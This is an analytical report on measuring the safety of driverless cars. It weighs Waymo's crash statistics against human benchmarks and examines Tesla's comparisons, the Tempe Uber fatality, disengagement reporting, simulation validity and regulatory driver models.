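The last column treats the human rates as exact and accounts only for chance variation in Waymo's crash count. The Austin figure comes from IIHS's summary of the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The paper itself gives +3%, apparently calculated from rounded rates. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over the distance Waymo drove in Austin, and Waymo had two. With one crash instead of two, the figure would have been −48%, so it isn't useful evidence of how Waymo compares with human drivers in Austin.

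The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, because 25 crashes is a reasonable sample. The benchmark there includes places quieter than the city, which probably makes Waymo look worse than it should. The Phoenix comparison may make Waymo look better than it should, because the human count there includes milder crashes. Arizona's threshold for reporting damage was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

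The mix of cities hardly affects the combined figure, although San Francisco accounted for a third of Waymo's miles and only an eighth of the human miles. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles in that city gives a total of 192 expected crashes, a gap of 67% from the actual number.

The type of crash matters much more. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle in two of the two-vehicle crashes, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars in 13, a rate only 40% below the human one, and chance could explain that difference. Single-vehicle crashes were 85% less frequent. Jang compares the share of crashes of each type, without using mileage, and finds much the same pattern. Single-vehicle crashes and collisions in which one car turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers.

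### Waymo's own studies and the insurance claims

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called the IIHS work an independent study. The researchers are independent, but they relied on Waymo's data. They coded crash accounts that Waymo wrote, and their mileage comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, Waymo's own study of 56.7 million driverless miles. The two studies cover largely the same driving. If Waymo had overstated its mileage, both would be wrong in the same direction. Their agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one way of matching the records, but it doesn't help establish whether the records are right.

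Kusano and colleagues split the crashes into eleven types and, like IIHS, found fewer single-vehicle crashes with injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. An earlier Waymo paper, covering 7.1 million miles, reported 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

Insurance claims don't depend on what drivers tell the police. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues compared third-party liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Other people file these claims to make the insured side pay, so they come closer to measuring crashes the car was responsible for. Property-damage claims were 88% lower for the driverless cars, and injury claims were 92% lower. Waymo (2024) reads this as robust evidence that it had no responsibility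 in the vast majority of its cars' collisions. The percentages are based on only nine property claims and two injury claims. About 25 injury claims would be expected, so the gap is far too big to be luck, but a third claim would noticeably change the exact percentage. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re produced the study together, so it isn't an independent check.

Waymo's latest figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million driverless miles. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences it publishes.

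| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Difference | Range allowing for chance (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% | −85% to −79% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% | −85% to −77% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% | −99% to −85% |

Waymo has now driven enough to settle the first two outcomes, both overall and in each of the five cities where it reports them. In Austin, where IIHS had two crashes to analyze, Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles. The third outcome is also clear for the fleet as a whole, although the count may be incomplete. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if a police report records it as serious, and it marks a case "unknown" if it has not obtained the report before publishing. The count of three could therefore rise to five or six, which would still be about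 90% below the benchmark.

Quartz (2026) described an earlier release of these figures as a comparison with people driving "identical routes". That overstates the match, because Waymo weights small areas of each city and has no record of people driving the same routes as its cars.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on comparable roads. At that rate, average drivers would have had about one fatal crash in the study's 50 million miles and a one-in-three chance of having none, so Waymo's having none is very little evidence that its rate is lower. Over 271 million miles, average drivers would be expected to have about six, and Waymo would need to have had no more than one for the difference to be statistically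 significant by the usual standard.

The total is close to the 275 million miles required under the zero-failure rule, but that rule applies only to a record without a death. NBC Bay Area reported that a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 was the first fatal one to involve a driverless car. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo. With so few fatal crashes, the result can depend on whether an analyst counts one like that.

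### Is the average driver the right comparison?

The human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and many drivers in old cars. Waymo says that these are the drivers its cars replace, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare a fleet with either average drivers or sober, attentive ones, but add that a crash rate below that of humans doesn't by itself make the fleet safe.

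In the insurance study, Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Those newer cars therefore had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. Impaired driving could explain more. If drunk drivers caused 30% of the human crashes in the IIHS study while driving a negligible share of the miles, leaving them out would cut the human rate to 2.84 and Waymo's advantage from 68% to 55%. Bad driving of this kind would have to account for about two thirds of all human crashes to remove the advantage completely. Beating the average driver is still a weak standard for a safety case, because most drivers are better than that average.

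Ride-hail drivers may be a fairer comparison. They work in the same districts and stop at the kerb just as often. They are also more likely to be sober than the average driver late at night, so it isn't obvious whether a benchmark based on them would be higher or lower. Waymo says that no public data cover such drivers across a wide range of outcomes, but some data exist for San Francisco. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites 2024 work by Chen and Shladover that compared Uber drivers there with supervised automated cars and with the driverless cars of Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. Ride-hail companies could settle the question by publishing their crash and mileage records.

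Fleets also choose where and when they drive. Weighting by area doesn't adjust for which streets they use within a district. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, though the limit is missing for almost a quarter of the latter. Crashes on slower roads are milder, so road type may explain some of the difference in injuries, but estimating how much would require mileage by speed limit. Waymo also acknowledges that its cities get no appreciable snow, so the comparison cannot support a claim about driving in snow.

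Empty cars explain another part of the difference. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but about half of Waymo's cars in the reportable crashes were empty. Jang compared crashes that met a severity threshold and found an injury in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human-driven cars. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo's best evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole effect is that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

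### Who gets the benefit?

The average crash rate can fall while one group fares worse. Crashes involving cyclists made up only 1.2% of the human crashes in the IIHS study. If Waymo's cars had crashed with cyclists at three times the human rate, their overall advantage would have slipped from 68% to 66%, a change few people would have noticed. The study found a cyclist crash rate 19% above the human rate, but this was based on three crashes and is compatible with anything from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's later data are more informative, with nine injury crashes with cyclists where the benchmark predicts 65, and seven with pedestrians where it predicts 93. On those figures, Waymo's cars have not made their passengers safer by putting people outside at greater risk.

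The benefit is uneven. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself are 95% below the benchmark. Subtracting these from crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle leaves those in which only another vehicle's airbag deployed, which are down by only a little over half. Rear-end collisions have also fallen less than injury crashes overall. Waymo had 88 that caused injury, against an expected 169, and they make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected of human drivers. People following a robotaxi have gained much less than people inside it. This gives developers a reason to measure rear-end collisions separately, but it doesn't show that Waymo's braking causes them, because a car that rarely hits anything will mostly be involved in crashes that others cause.

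Rates per mile also miss any harm from additional driving. Whether robotaxis increase total crashes depends on how much human driving they replace. At 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they can drive about 4.6 extra miles for each human mile they replace before injury crashes increase. If a passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a train, the trip replaces no human driving and adds risk, however good the car is. Waymo therefore gets the arithmetic wrong when it argues that its cars could raise the number of crashes only if they increased total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. Teoh and colleagues note that more traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the population. Measuring this effect requires data on how passengers would otherwise have travelled and how far the cars drive empty between trips.

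### Tesla and the national average

Tesla's comparisons with human drivers did not match road type, car age or crash severity. For years, Tesla published the miles driven per crash by cars using Autopilot, a level 2 system that the driver must supervise, beside a much lower figure for the United States as a whole. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, whereas the national figure covers every kind of road and cars of every age. Tesla also counted crashes in which an airbag or another restraint had fired, while the national figure came from police reports, which include many milder crashes.

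Differences in road type alone can make a system look safer than human drivers. Suppose people have one crash per million miles on motorways and three on other roads, and do 30% of their driving on motorways. Their average is 2.4 crashes per million miles. A system with the same crash rate as people on each type of road, but which does 90% of its driving on motorways, will average 1.2. Its maker can then report half as many crashes per mile as human drivers.

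Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, adjusted Tesla's crash figures for road type and driver age, which removed most or all of Autopilot's apparent advantage over Teslas driven without it. Tesla did not publish its own road mix or driver ages, so he took them from studies of other people's everyday driving. His analysis is therefore better at showing that Tesla's safety claim was unsupported than at establishing Autopilot's true effect.

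Crash counts that ignore miles driven can make a system look riskier than it is. Tesla accounts for most of the federal crash reports about level 2 systems, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, too late for the IIHS study. According to IIHS, only Waymo voluntarily releases its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a comparable crash rate for Tesla's service or any other company's. Even with mileage data, a rate for the early months in Austin would not be comparable, because a Tesla employee rode in the passenger seat and could stop the car, and the crash count omits any crash the employee prevented.

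## What does a record built with a human on board say about the system alone?

Like Tesla in its first months in Austin, most developers test with a person in the vehicle who can step in. A *safety driver* supervises the automation and takes over when needed, so the crash record reflects how the car and the person performed together. A developer who removes the safety driver because that record is good is using the supervised car as an analogue for the car alone. Even if the software, sensors and streets are the same, the person may have kept the car safe. Koopman and colleagues compare this kind of backup to a child's training wheels.

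Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the two as one combined system. Its observed failure rate includes this product:

observed failure rate = automation's failure rate × share of failures that the human does not catch

Suppose the automation makes one dangerous error per 10,000 miles, meaning an error that ends in a crash unless somebody steps in. If the safety driver catches 99% of them, the car crashes once per million miles, about a quarter of the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study. Without the safety driver, it would crash 100 times per million miles, about 25 times the human rate. Very different cars can produce the same supervised record:

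| Dangerous errors by the automation | Share the safety driver catches | Crashes per million miles with the safety driver | Crashes per million miles without |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 miles | 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 |
| One per 10,000 miles | 99% | 1 | 100 |
| One per 100,000 miles | 90% | 1 | 10 |

More supervised miles would give a better estimate of the third column but no information about the fourth. The two rates also affect each other. Koopman and Osyk point out that supervision gets harder as the automation matures, because people pay less attention to a machine that rarely fails. If an update makes errors ten times rarer but the share the supervisor catches drops from 99% to 80%, the supervised car will crash twice as often.

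### What drivers do before anything goes wrong

A log shows a takeover when a safety driver catches an error, but shows nothing when the driver avoids the situation that might have led to one. Koopman, Kane and Black describe this problem in *The Human Filter Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), using the hypothetical example of an automatic emergency braking system that handles obstacles in tight bends poorly. If drivers habitually slow down for such bends, the system rarely faces the problem and its record looks clean. An automated car that takes the bend as fast as its tyres allow would expose the weakness.

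Suppose an obstacle in a bend comes into view 30 metres ahead. A human driver doing 30 km/h would reach it in 3.6 seconds, and an automated car doing 60 km/h would reach it in 1.8 seconds. A braking system that needs 2.5 seconds' warning could have a perfect record with human drivers who slow down for the bend, but fail every time at the higher speed. The developer can check whether the human-driven record applies by comparing the speeds at which people and the automated car enter the same bends. If those speeds hardly overlap, millions of miles with human drivers provide little evidence about how the system would perform in the faster car.

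Human crash data can also mislead developers when they choose what to test. Koopman, Kane and Black warn against validating a car only in situations where people often crash. The automation might handle all of those and still fail in situations that people deal with safely every day.

### The duties that pass to the automation

Drivers also compensate for faulty parts. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate the hazard from a malfunction by its severity, by exposure and by *controllability*, which is how well a competent driver could deal with it. If a driver could usually cope, the part may have to meet less strict requirements. Those requirements may be too weak for a driverless car unless the automation can cope just as well. Koopman and colleagues call this the implicit controllability pitfall and list duties that they have seen engineers leave to the driver:

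- pressing the brake pedal hard when power assistance fails
- keeping control after a tyre bursts
- finding a path after debris has badly damaged the windscreen
- pumping the brakes by hand when the anti-lock system times out on a slippery road
- bringing the car to a stop by ambient light after the headlights fail at speed
- counteracting engine power that nobody asked for

Some of these duties change form. For example, a cracked windscreen matters less for a car with sensors on its roof, but debris can hit the sensors too.

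A firm that fits its automation to another manufacturer's car may never see the analysis that contains these assumptions. Koopman and colleagues advise it to analyze the car's possible malfunctions itself. It should also treat any defect reported on comparable production cars as credible, even one as odd as a drivetrain that signals the opposite of the car's direction of travel. Crash records are a poor substitute for defect reports here because they omit every malfunction that a driver handled without crashing.

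### Counting disengagements

Counts of takeovers seem to provide the number missing from the crash record. From 2014, California required companies testing automated cars on its roads to report *disengagements*, in which the safety driver took control because of a technology failure or another concern. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), the reports include each car's monthly mileage and the date, location and stated cause of each disengagement. Waymo and Cruise each had about one per 10,000 miles between December 2017 and November 2019. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites one manufacturer's 2019 rate of 76 per million miles, or about one per 13,000 miles. It adds that the data do not identify the underlying failure, and that testing a new component will probably produce a different rate from testing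 a finished system.

It isn't clear which takeovers California required companies to count. The *Final Statement of Reasons* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of the automated mode, including routine and precautionary ones. But *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes the state's definition as limited to certain takeovers relevant to safety.

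Schwall and colleagues at Waymo counted every disengagement in the Phoenix area and found that fewer than one in 1,000 would have led to contact with anything. They identified 27 that would have, which implies at least 27,000 disengagements in 6.1 million miles, or at least one every 226 miles. That is more than 40 times the rate Waymo reported in California. The roads differ, but most of the gap probably comes from how disengagements are defined.

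A vague definition also makes under-reporting easier. Koopman and colleagues warn that judging a system's maturity by a fall in disengagements puts pressure on the developer to report fewer. The developer could classify borderline takeovers as routine or test on easier streets. It could also tell safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would reduce the count but make testing more dangerous.

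Studies of the Californian data have found few firm results. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews earlier work, including one study that found a strong correlation between automated miles and accidents. This is expected, because more driving gives more chances to crash. Another study found that disengagements started by the automation became rarer while those started by drivers remained frequent, and attributed this to a lack of trust. But the automation can only hand over when it detects a problem, so the drivers may have been catching errors that it missed.

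The reports are even weaker evidence for comparing companies. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) finds that they often give too little information about where and when the cars drove to compare their safety with that of other systems or human drivers. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, add that disengagements do not measure safety. The California DMV agrees that it did not design the reports for comparing companies. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) also notes that they leave out simulation, private roads and testing in other states.

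California approved new rules in April 2026 that drop disengagement reports because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report, among other things, takeovers in response to a system failure.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

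The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing.

The system identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The safety driver was supposed to act instead, but she got no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down for five of the last six seconds.

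The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of its safety drivers, and the pedestrian's impairment by drugs.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016, and its car had not hit a pedestrian in any of them. By the zero-failure rule, 50,000 trips without hitting a pedestrian support a claim of less than one such collision per 16,700 trips, but only for the car with its safety driver. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing the road outside crosswalks. The crash record doesn't show how often the software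 coped with those people and how often a driver stepped in.

Uber also had evidence against its assumption that its safety drivers were attentive. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, although it rarely checked its videos of them. The driver in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, had no reprimands and had received a performance award. The NTSB found no sign that anyone at Uber had looked at her videos.

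In autumn 2017, Uber went from two people in each car to one, so its earlier record came from better supervised cars. It had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off in automated mode, because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking active, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

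Koopman and Osyk set out three conditions for a credible safety case for supervised testing:

- The supervisor is alert and able to respond in time.
- The supervisor manages the automation's failures adequately.
- The automation fails in ways, and at a rate, that a human can supervise effectively.

Cameras that track the driver's gaze can test the first condition, and staged failures on a closed track can test the second. The third is the hardest to check. In Tempe, an attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian but had no way of knowing that the software had misjudged her path. Waiting to see if the car braked would have used some of the few seconds available.

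These conditions are meant to protect the public during tests. A programme that meets them will have fewer crashes, so its crash record will reveal even less about the software alone. The takeovers then become the main evidence. California's new rule may miss important takeovers, because it defines a system failure as a malfunction or degradation. Uber's system reported no failure on the Tempe trip, so if the driver had braked in time, it is unclear whether her takeover would count under the rule. A separate requirement to report hard braking might cover it.

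### Replaying the takeovers

Supervised driving can still provide useful evidence if the developer works out what would have happened without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues did this for Waymo's 2019 driving in the Phoenix area:

1. They started a simulation from the car's position and speed just before the takeover. They gave the recorded sensor data to the software version that had been running at the time.
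2. They checked whether the simulated car's path overlapped with the recorded path of another road user.
3. If it did, they replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved.
4. If the two still touched, they counted a contact and estimated its severity.

The cars had 20 real contacts, and the replay added 27 that the safety drivers had prevented. Two of the real contacts were more severe in simulation, so the table below counts them as simulated.

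| Type of contact | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, typically at junctions | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

A safety driver can often brake for a lorry that runs a stop sign, but can do little when another driver hits the car from behind. The safety drivers therefore prevented nearly all the angled collisions, and judging only by the collisions that actually happened, being hit from behind would seem to be the main problem. On comparable American roads, angled collisions make up 24% of fatal crashes, against 5% for rear-end collisions.

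Later driving offers a rough check on the total. The real contacts come to 3.3 per million miles, or 7.7 with the replayed ones included. IIHS researchers counted 372 crashes of any severity in 49.96 million driverless miles, or 7.4 per million. The close match is encouraging, but it may be partly luck because the cities, software and reporting rules were different.

The replay relies on assumptions, especially about how other people would have reacted. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the safety driver takes over to keep up speed. The car behind never has to brake. If the replay lets the first car keep slowing but leaves the car behind on its recorded path, it may show a collision that the driver behind would have avoided. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls understanding these reactions critical.

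For simplicity, Schwall and colleagues used models that give a single reaction to each situation, although real drivers vary. If ten takeovers each had a 30% chance of ending in contact, simulations using a model of a typical driver might show none, when about three would be expected. In one case, a car was driving the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The researchers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, and the simulation ended with a 29 mph impact. With a different assumption, there might have been no contact.

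Schwall and colleagues used the 2019 versions of the software because engineers had since used those same takeovers to improve it, and a replay with the latest version could be misleading. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash has this weakness. With software from six months after the crash, the simulated car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber had changed the software in response to the crash, so the result shows that the new version could handle that pedestrian but is weak evidence about the next unexpected one.

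Outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis, because Waymo holds the sensor logs and keeps its models of human reactions proprietary. Lin and colleagues accept that a meaningful evaluation may require an operator's access, but they want transparent methods and independent replication where feasible.

The replay also covers only the few seconds after a takeover, which is too short to show everything the system would have done without the human. If a safety driver switches off the automation before a long stretch of roadworks, the developer can simulate the car's approach but still has no evidence of how it would have driven through them.

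## Can a simulation or a model driver stand in for the road?

To find out how the car would have driven through those roadworks, a developer can build them in a simulator and let the automation drive all the way through. The simulator replaces the physical world, and a chosen set of test scenarios replaces the mix of situations a fleet would meet. If the developer also wants to know whether a human would have avoided a crash, a model driver replaces the people who might have been at the wheel. Any of these substitutes can be wrong even if the others are sound, so each needs its own check.

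### Matching simulated runs with real ones

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving, known as the *reality gap*. If driving is easier in the simulator than on the road, real failures never appear in testing and the developer gains false confidence. If it is harder, engineers spend time on failures that exist only in the simulator. Crude graphics may not affect how the car drives, and a simulator with convincing graphics can still have brakes that respond too quickly. The developer therefore has to compare the simulator with the road on the quantity that a particular claim depends on.

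The claim that the shuttle stops in time depends on its stopping distance. The developer could make 59 stops on a closed track, repeat each one in the simulator, and record how much further the real shuttle travelled. Suppose the largest difference is 1.2 metres. If more than 5% of real stops overshot the simulation by more than that, the chance of seeing none of them in 59 attempts would be under 5% (0.95^59 = 4.8%). So the developer can add 1.2 metres to every simulated stopping distance and say, with 95% confidence, that this covers at least 95% of real stops. With this margin, a simulated stop that ends 0.8 metres short of a pedestrian counts as a failure.

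These must be new stops, because a simulator will match the data that engineers used to tune it. The bound also applies only to conditions like those on the track, but developers want simulators mainly for situations they can't safely stage, such as a child running out on an icy morning. They have to measure the error where real tests are possible and assume that it is no larger elsewhere. Once the system is in service, they can test some of that assumption by replaying every hard stop on the road in the simulator and checking whether the difference stays within 1.2 metres.

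Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran matched trials of two driving systems with a small-scale car on indoor tracks. One system used a neural network to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The other found obstacles with a depth sensor, then planned a path around them. They tested both systems in four settings: the real world, full simulation, the real car driving on simulated sensor data, and "mixed reality", where software adds virtual objects to the real sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or outside the lane.

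| System and track | Reality | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, hard layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, hard layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

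On an easier layout, neither system failed in any of the four set-ups, so a developer who had compared only those runs would have found no gap. The simulator underestimated the camera system's performance on one track and overestimated it in the other room, and no single safety margin can correct both errors.

The researchers also traced one of the discrepancies to failures in perception, which the simulated sensor had made too easy. When they gave the depth-sensor system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation. The simulated steering was also inaccurate. On left turns, the simulated car's turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres, but on right turns it was only 0.16 metres too small. The researchers suspect that the simulated car was calibrated on right turns.

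These samples are small, so eight simulated runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 31%. The camera system's reversal on the hard layout is much harder to attribute to chance. Mixed reality also matched the real runs more closely than its failure counts alone show, because the car hit obstacles in the same place. But a model car is itself a stand-in, and according to the 2026 review, small-scale physical tests don't establish what a full-size vehicle will do.

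According to that review, only 61 of the 235 studies measured more than one of four things: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Unlike the experiment with true obstacle positions, even those measurements do not show which discrepancy changed a test's result. Regulators have started to address the credibility of simulation tools. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) includes principles for judging it in its regulation on driver assistance systems.

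### Every type of scenario, in the wrong proportions

A perfect simulator gives the right result for each scenario, but the overall risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs (exposure). Suppose the shuttle meets one person on each pass of its crossing, and the developer's test suite reflects the mix of people who used the crossing before the school opened.

| Who is at the crossing | Chance of a collision | Share of the suite | Share on the road now |
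|---|---|---|---|
| Someone walking | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 88.05% |
| Someone running | 1 in 10,000 | 9.95% | 9.95% |
| A child on a scooter | 1 in 100 | 0.05% | 2% |
| Collisions per million passes | | 16 | 211 |

The suite understates the risk by a factor of 13, even though it includes every type of person and a coverage check would find nothing missing.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, measure how well a suite matches the road. One of their measures is the total variation distance:

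D = ½ · Σ |πₖ − θₖ|

Here πₖ is the share of scenario type k in the suite and θₖ is its share on the road. D is 0 if the two sets of shares are identical and 1 if they have no type in common. For the crossing, D is only 1.95%, which is half the sum of two differences of 1.95%. The error in the risk can be as large as D multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest chances of a collision. In this example, that maximum is 195 collisions per million passes, which equals the actual error. A developer who sets a limit on D therefore has to consider how dangerous the worst scenario is.

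Nobody knows the true shares on the road, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate each one from a prior expectation and a count:

estimated share = (n₀·yₖ + cₖ) / (n₀ + n)

In this formula, yₖ is the share engineers expected for type k, cₖ is the number of times type k occurred in n observations, and n₀ is the number of observations the expectation counts as. Since engineers can rarely defend a single value of n₀, the method uses a range of values and gives a range of results.

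Suppose the shuttle's engineers expected a scooter once in 2,000 passes, but a camera then records six in 300. If they give their expectation the weight of 50 to 500 observations, they would estimate the share of passes with a scooter at between 0.8% and 1.7%. The outdated expectation pulls the whole range below the 2% that the camera recorded. The range also leaves out sampling error. With only six scooters recorded, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.3%. An honest report would give both kinds of uncertainty.

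The paper's example has 32 combinations of weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed. Its suite of 1,600 scenarios deliberately oversamples difficult ones, yet the reported mismatch is only 0.1% to 0.5%. That figure grows almost exactly in proportion to n₀ and would be zero if n₀ were zero, as would happen if the suite's own counts had been used as the road data. Comparing the suite directly with the example's assumed road frequencies gives a mismatch of about 11%. The example illustrates the arithmetic, but it is not evidence that such a suite is representative. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that test suites and road estimates often come from the same limited data, which can hide gaps they share.

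Testing a larger share of difficult scenarios than occurs on the road is sensible, provided that the developer corrects for it afterwards. The shuttle's developer can simulate 1,000 scooters and still give them a weight of 2% in the final estimate. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) does this for cut-ins. It uses 414,770 recorded cut-ins to estimate how often each combination of gap and speed difference occurs. It then judges which combinations are challenging using a standard model of how people follow other cars. Because that model represents human drivers, situations that are hard only for the automation may get too few tests at first.

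### The "competent and careful" driver

Some crashes are unavoidable for anyone, and a regulator has to decide which ones to hold against an automated car. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 function for motorways. It separates preventable from unpreventable situations by simulating a "competent and careful" human driver in three of them: another car cuts in, the car ahead swerves away to reveal a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. The regulation offers two driver models as guidance. For a cut-in, the first works as follows:

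1. The driver perceives the cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. The driver brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within two seconds.
4. The braking reaches 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) after 0.6 seconds.

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) points out that the regulation gives no source or rationale for these values. A 2022 document from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association gives some of the background.

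The model driver's delay of 1.15 seconds is the same however fast the other car moves across. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide, reaches the line after drifting 0.85 metres. When the model driver can first brake, the car is 0.1 metres over the line if it drifts at 0.5 metres per second, and 1.25 metres over if it drifts at 1.5 metres per second.

The second model uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of danger instead of a fixed threshold. It predicts the paths of both cars, then brakes gently for a slight risk and harder, up to 6 m/s², for an imminent one.

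Olleja and colleagues tested both models on 38 real cut-ins from a large American study of everyday driving. All were near-crashes in which an undistracted driver had braked in time. They removed the driver's braking from each recording, kept the car at a constant speed and let each model take over. If the car had not reacted, 24 of the 38 cut-ins would have ended in a crash.

| | First model | Second model |
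|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, without a crash | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the human | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |

In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast, as one would expect from the fixed delay. The second model was too cautious and once braked for a car two lanes away.

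The human drivers scored perfectly partly because the researchers sampled near-crashes, which leaves out anyone who crashed. The bias is probably small, because only three of the 685 cut-ins they started from were crashes. The researchers also excluded drivers who steered to avoid a crash, and they did not test the other two situations in the regulation.

If the model driver is too slow, the regulation classes some avoidable crashes as unpreventable, and a car can win approval without avoiding them. If the model is too cautious, the regulation can require more of the car than any human could manage. De Gelder and Op den Camp used simulations to estimate how often a skilled and attentive driver cannot avoid a collision, but they left checking whether their driver model was appropriate to later work.

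### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo compares its cars with a model called NIEON, which represents a non-impaired driver with "eyes on the conflict". Unlike the driver in the first UNECE model, this one reacts faster when a conflict develops faster. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) takes the response times from people who were looking at the road when the conflict began. The model fits a straight line between response time and *ramp-up time*, the time a conflict takes to build up. Moving the line up or down is roughly like choosing a slower or faster part of the population. Waymo uses a lower line, and so a faster driver, for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

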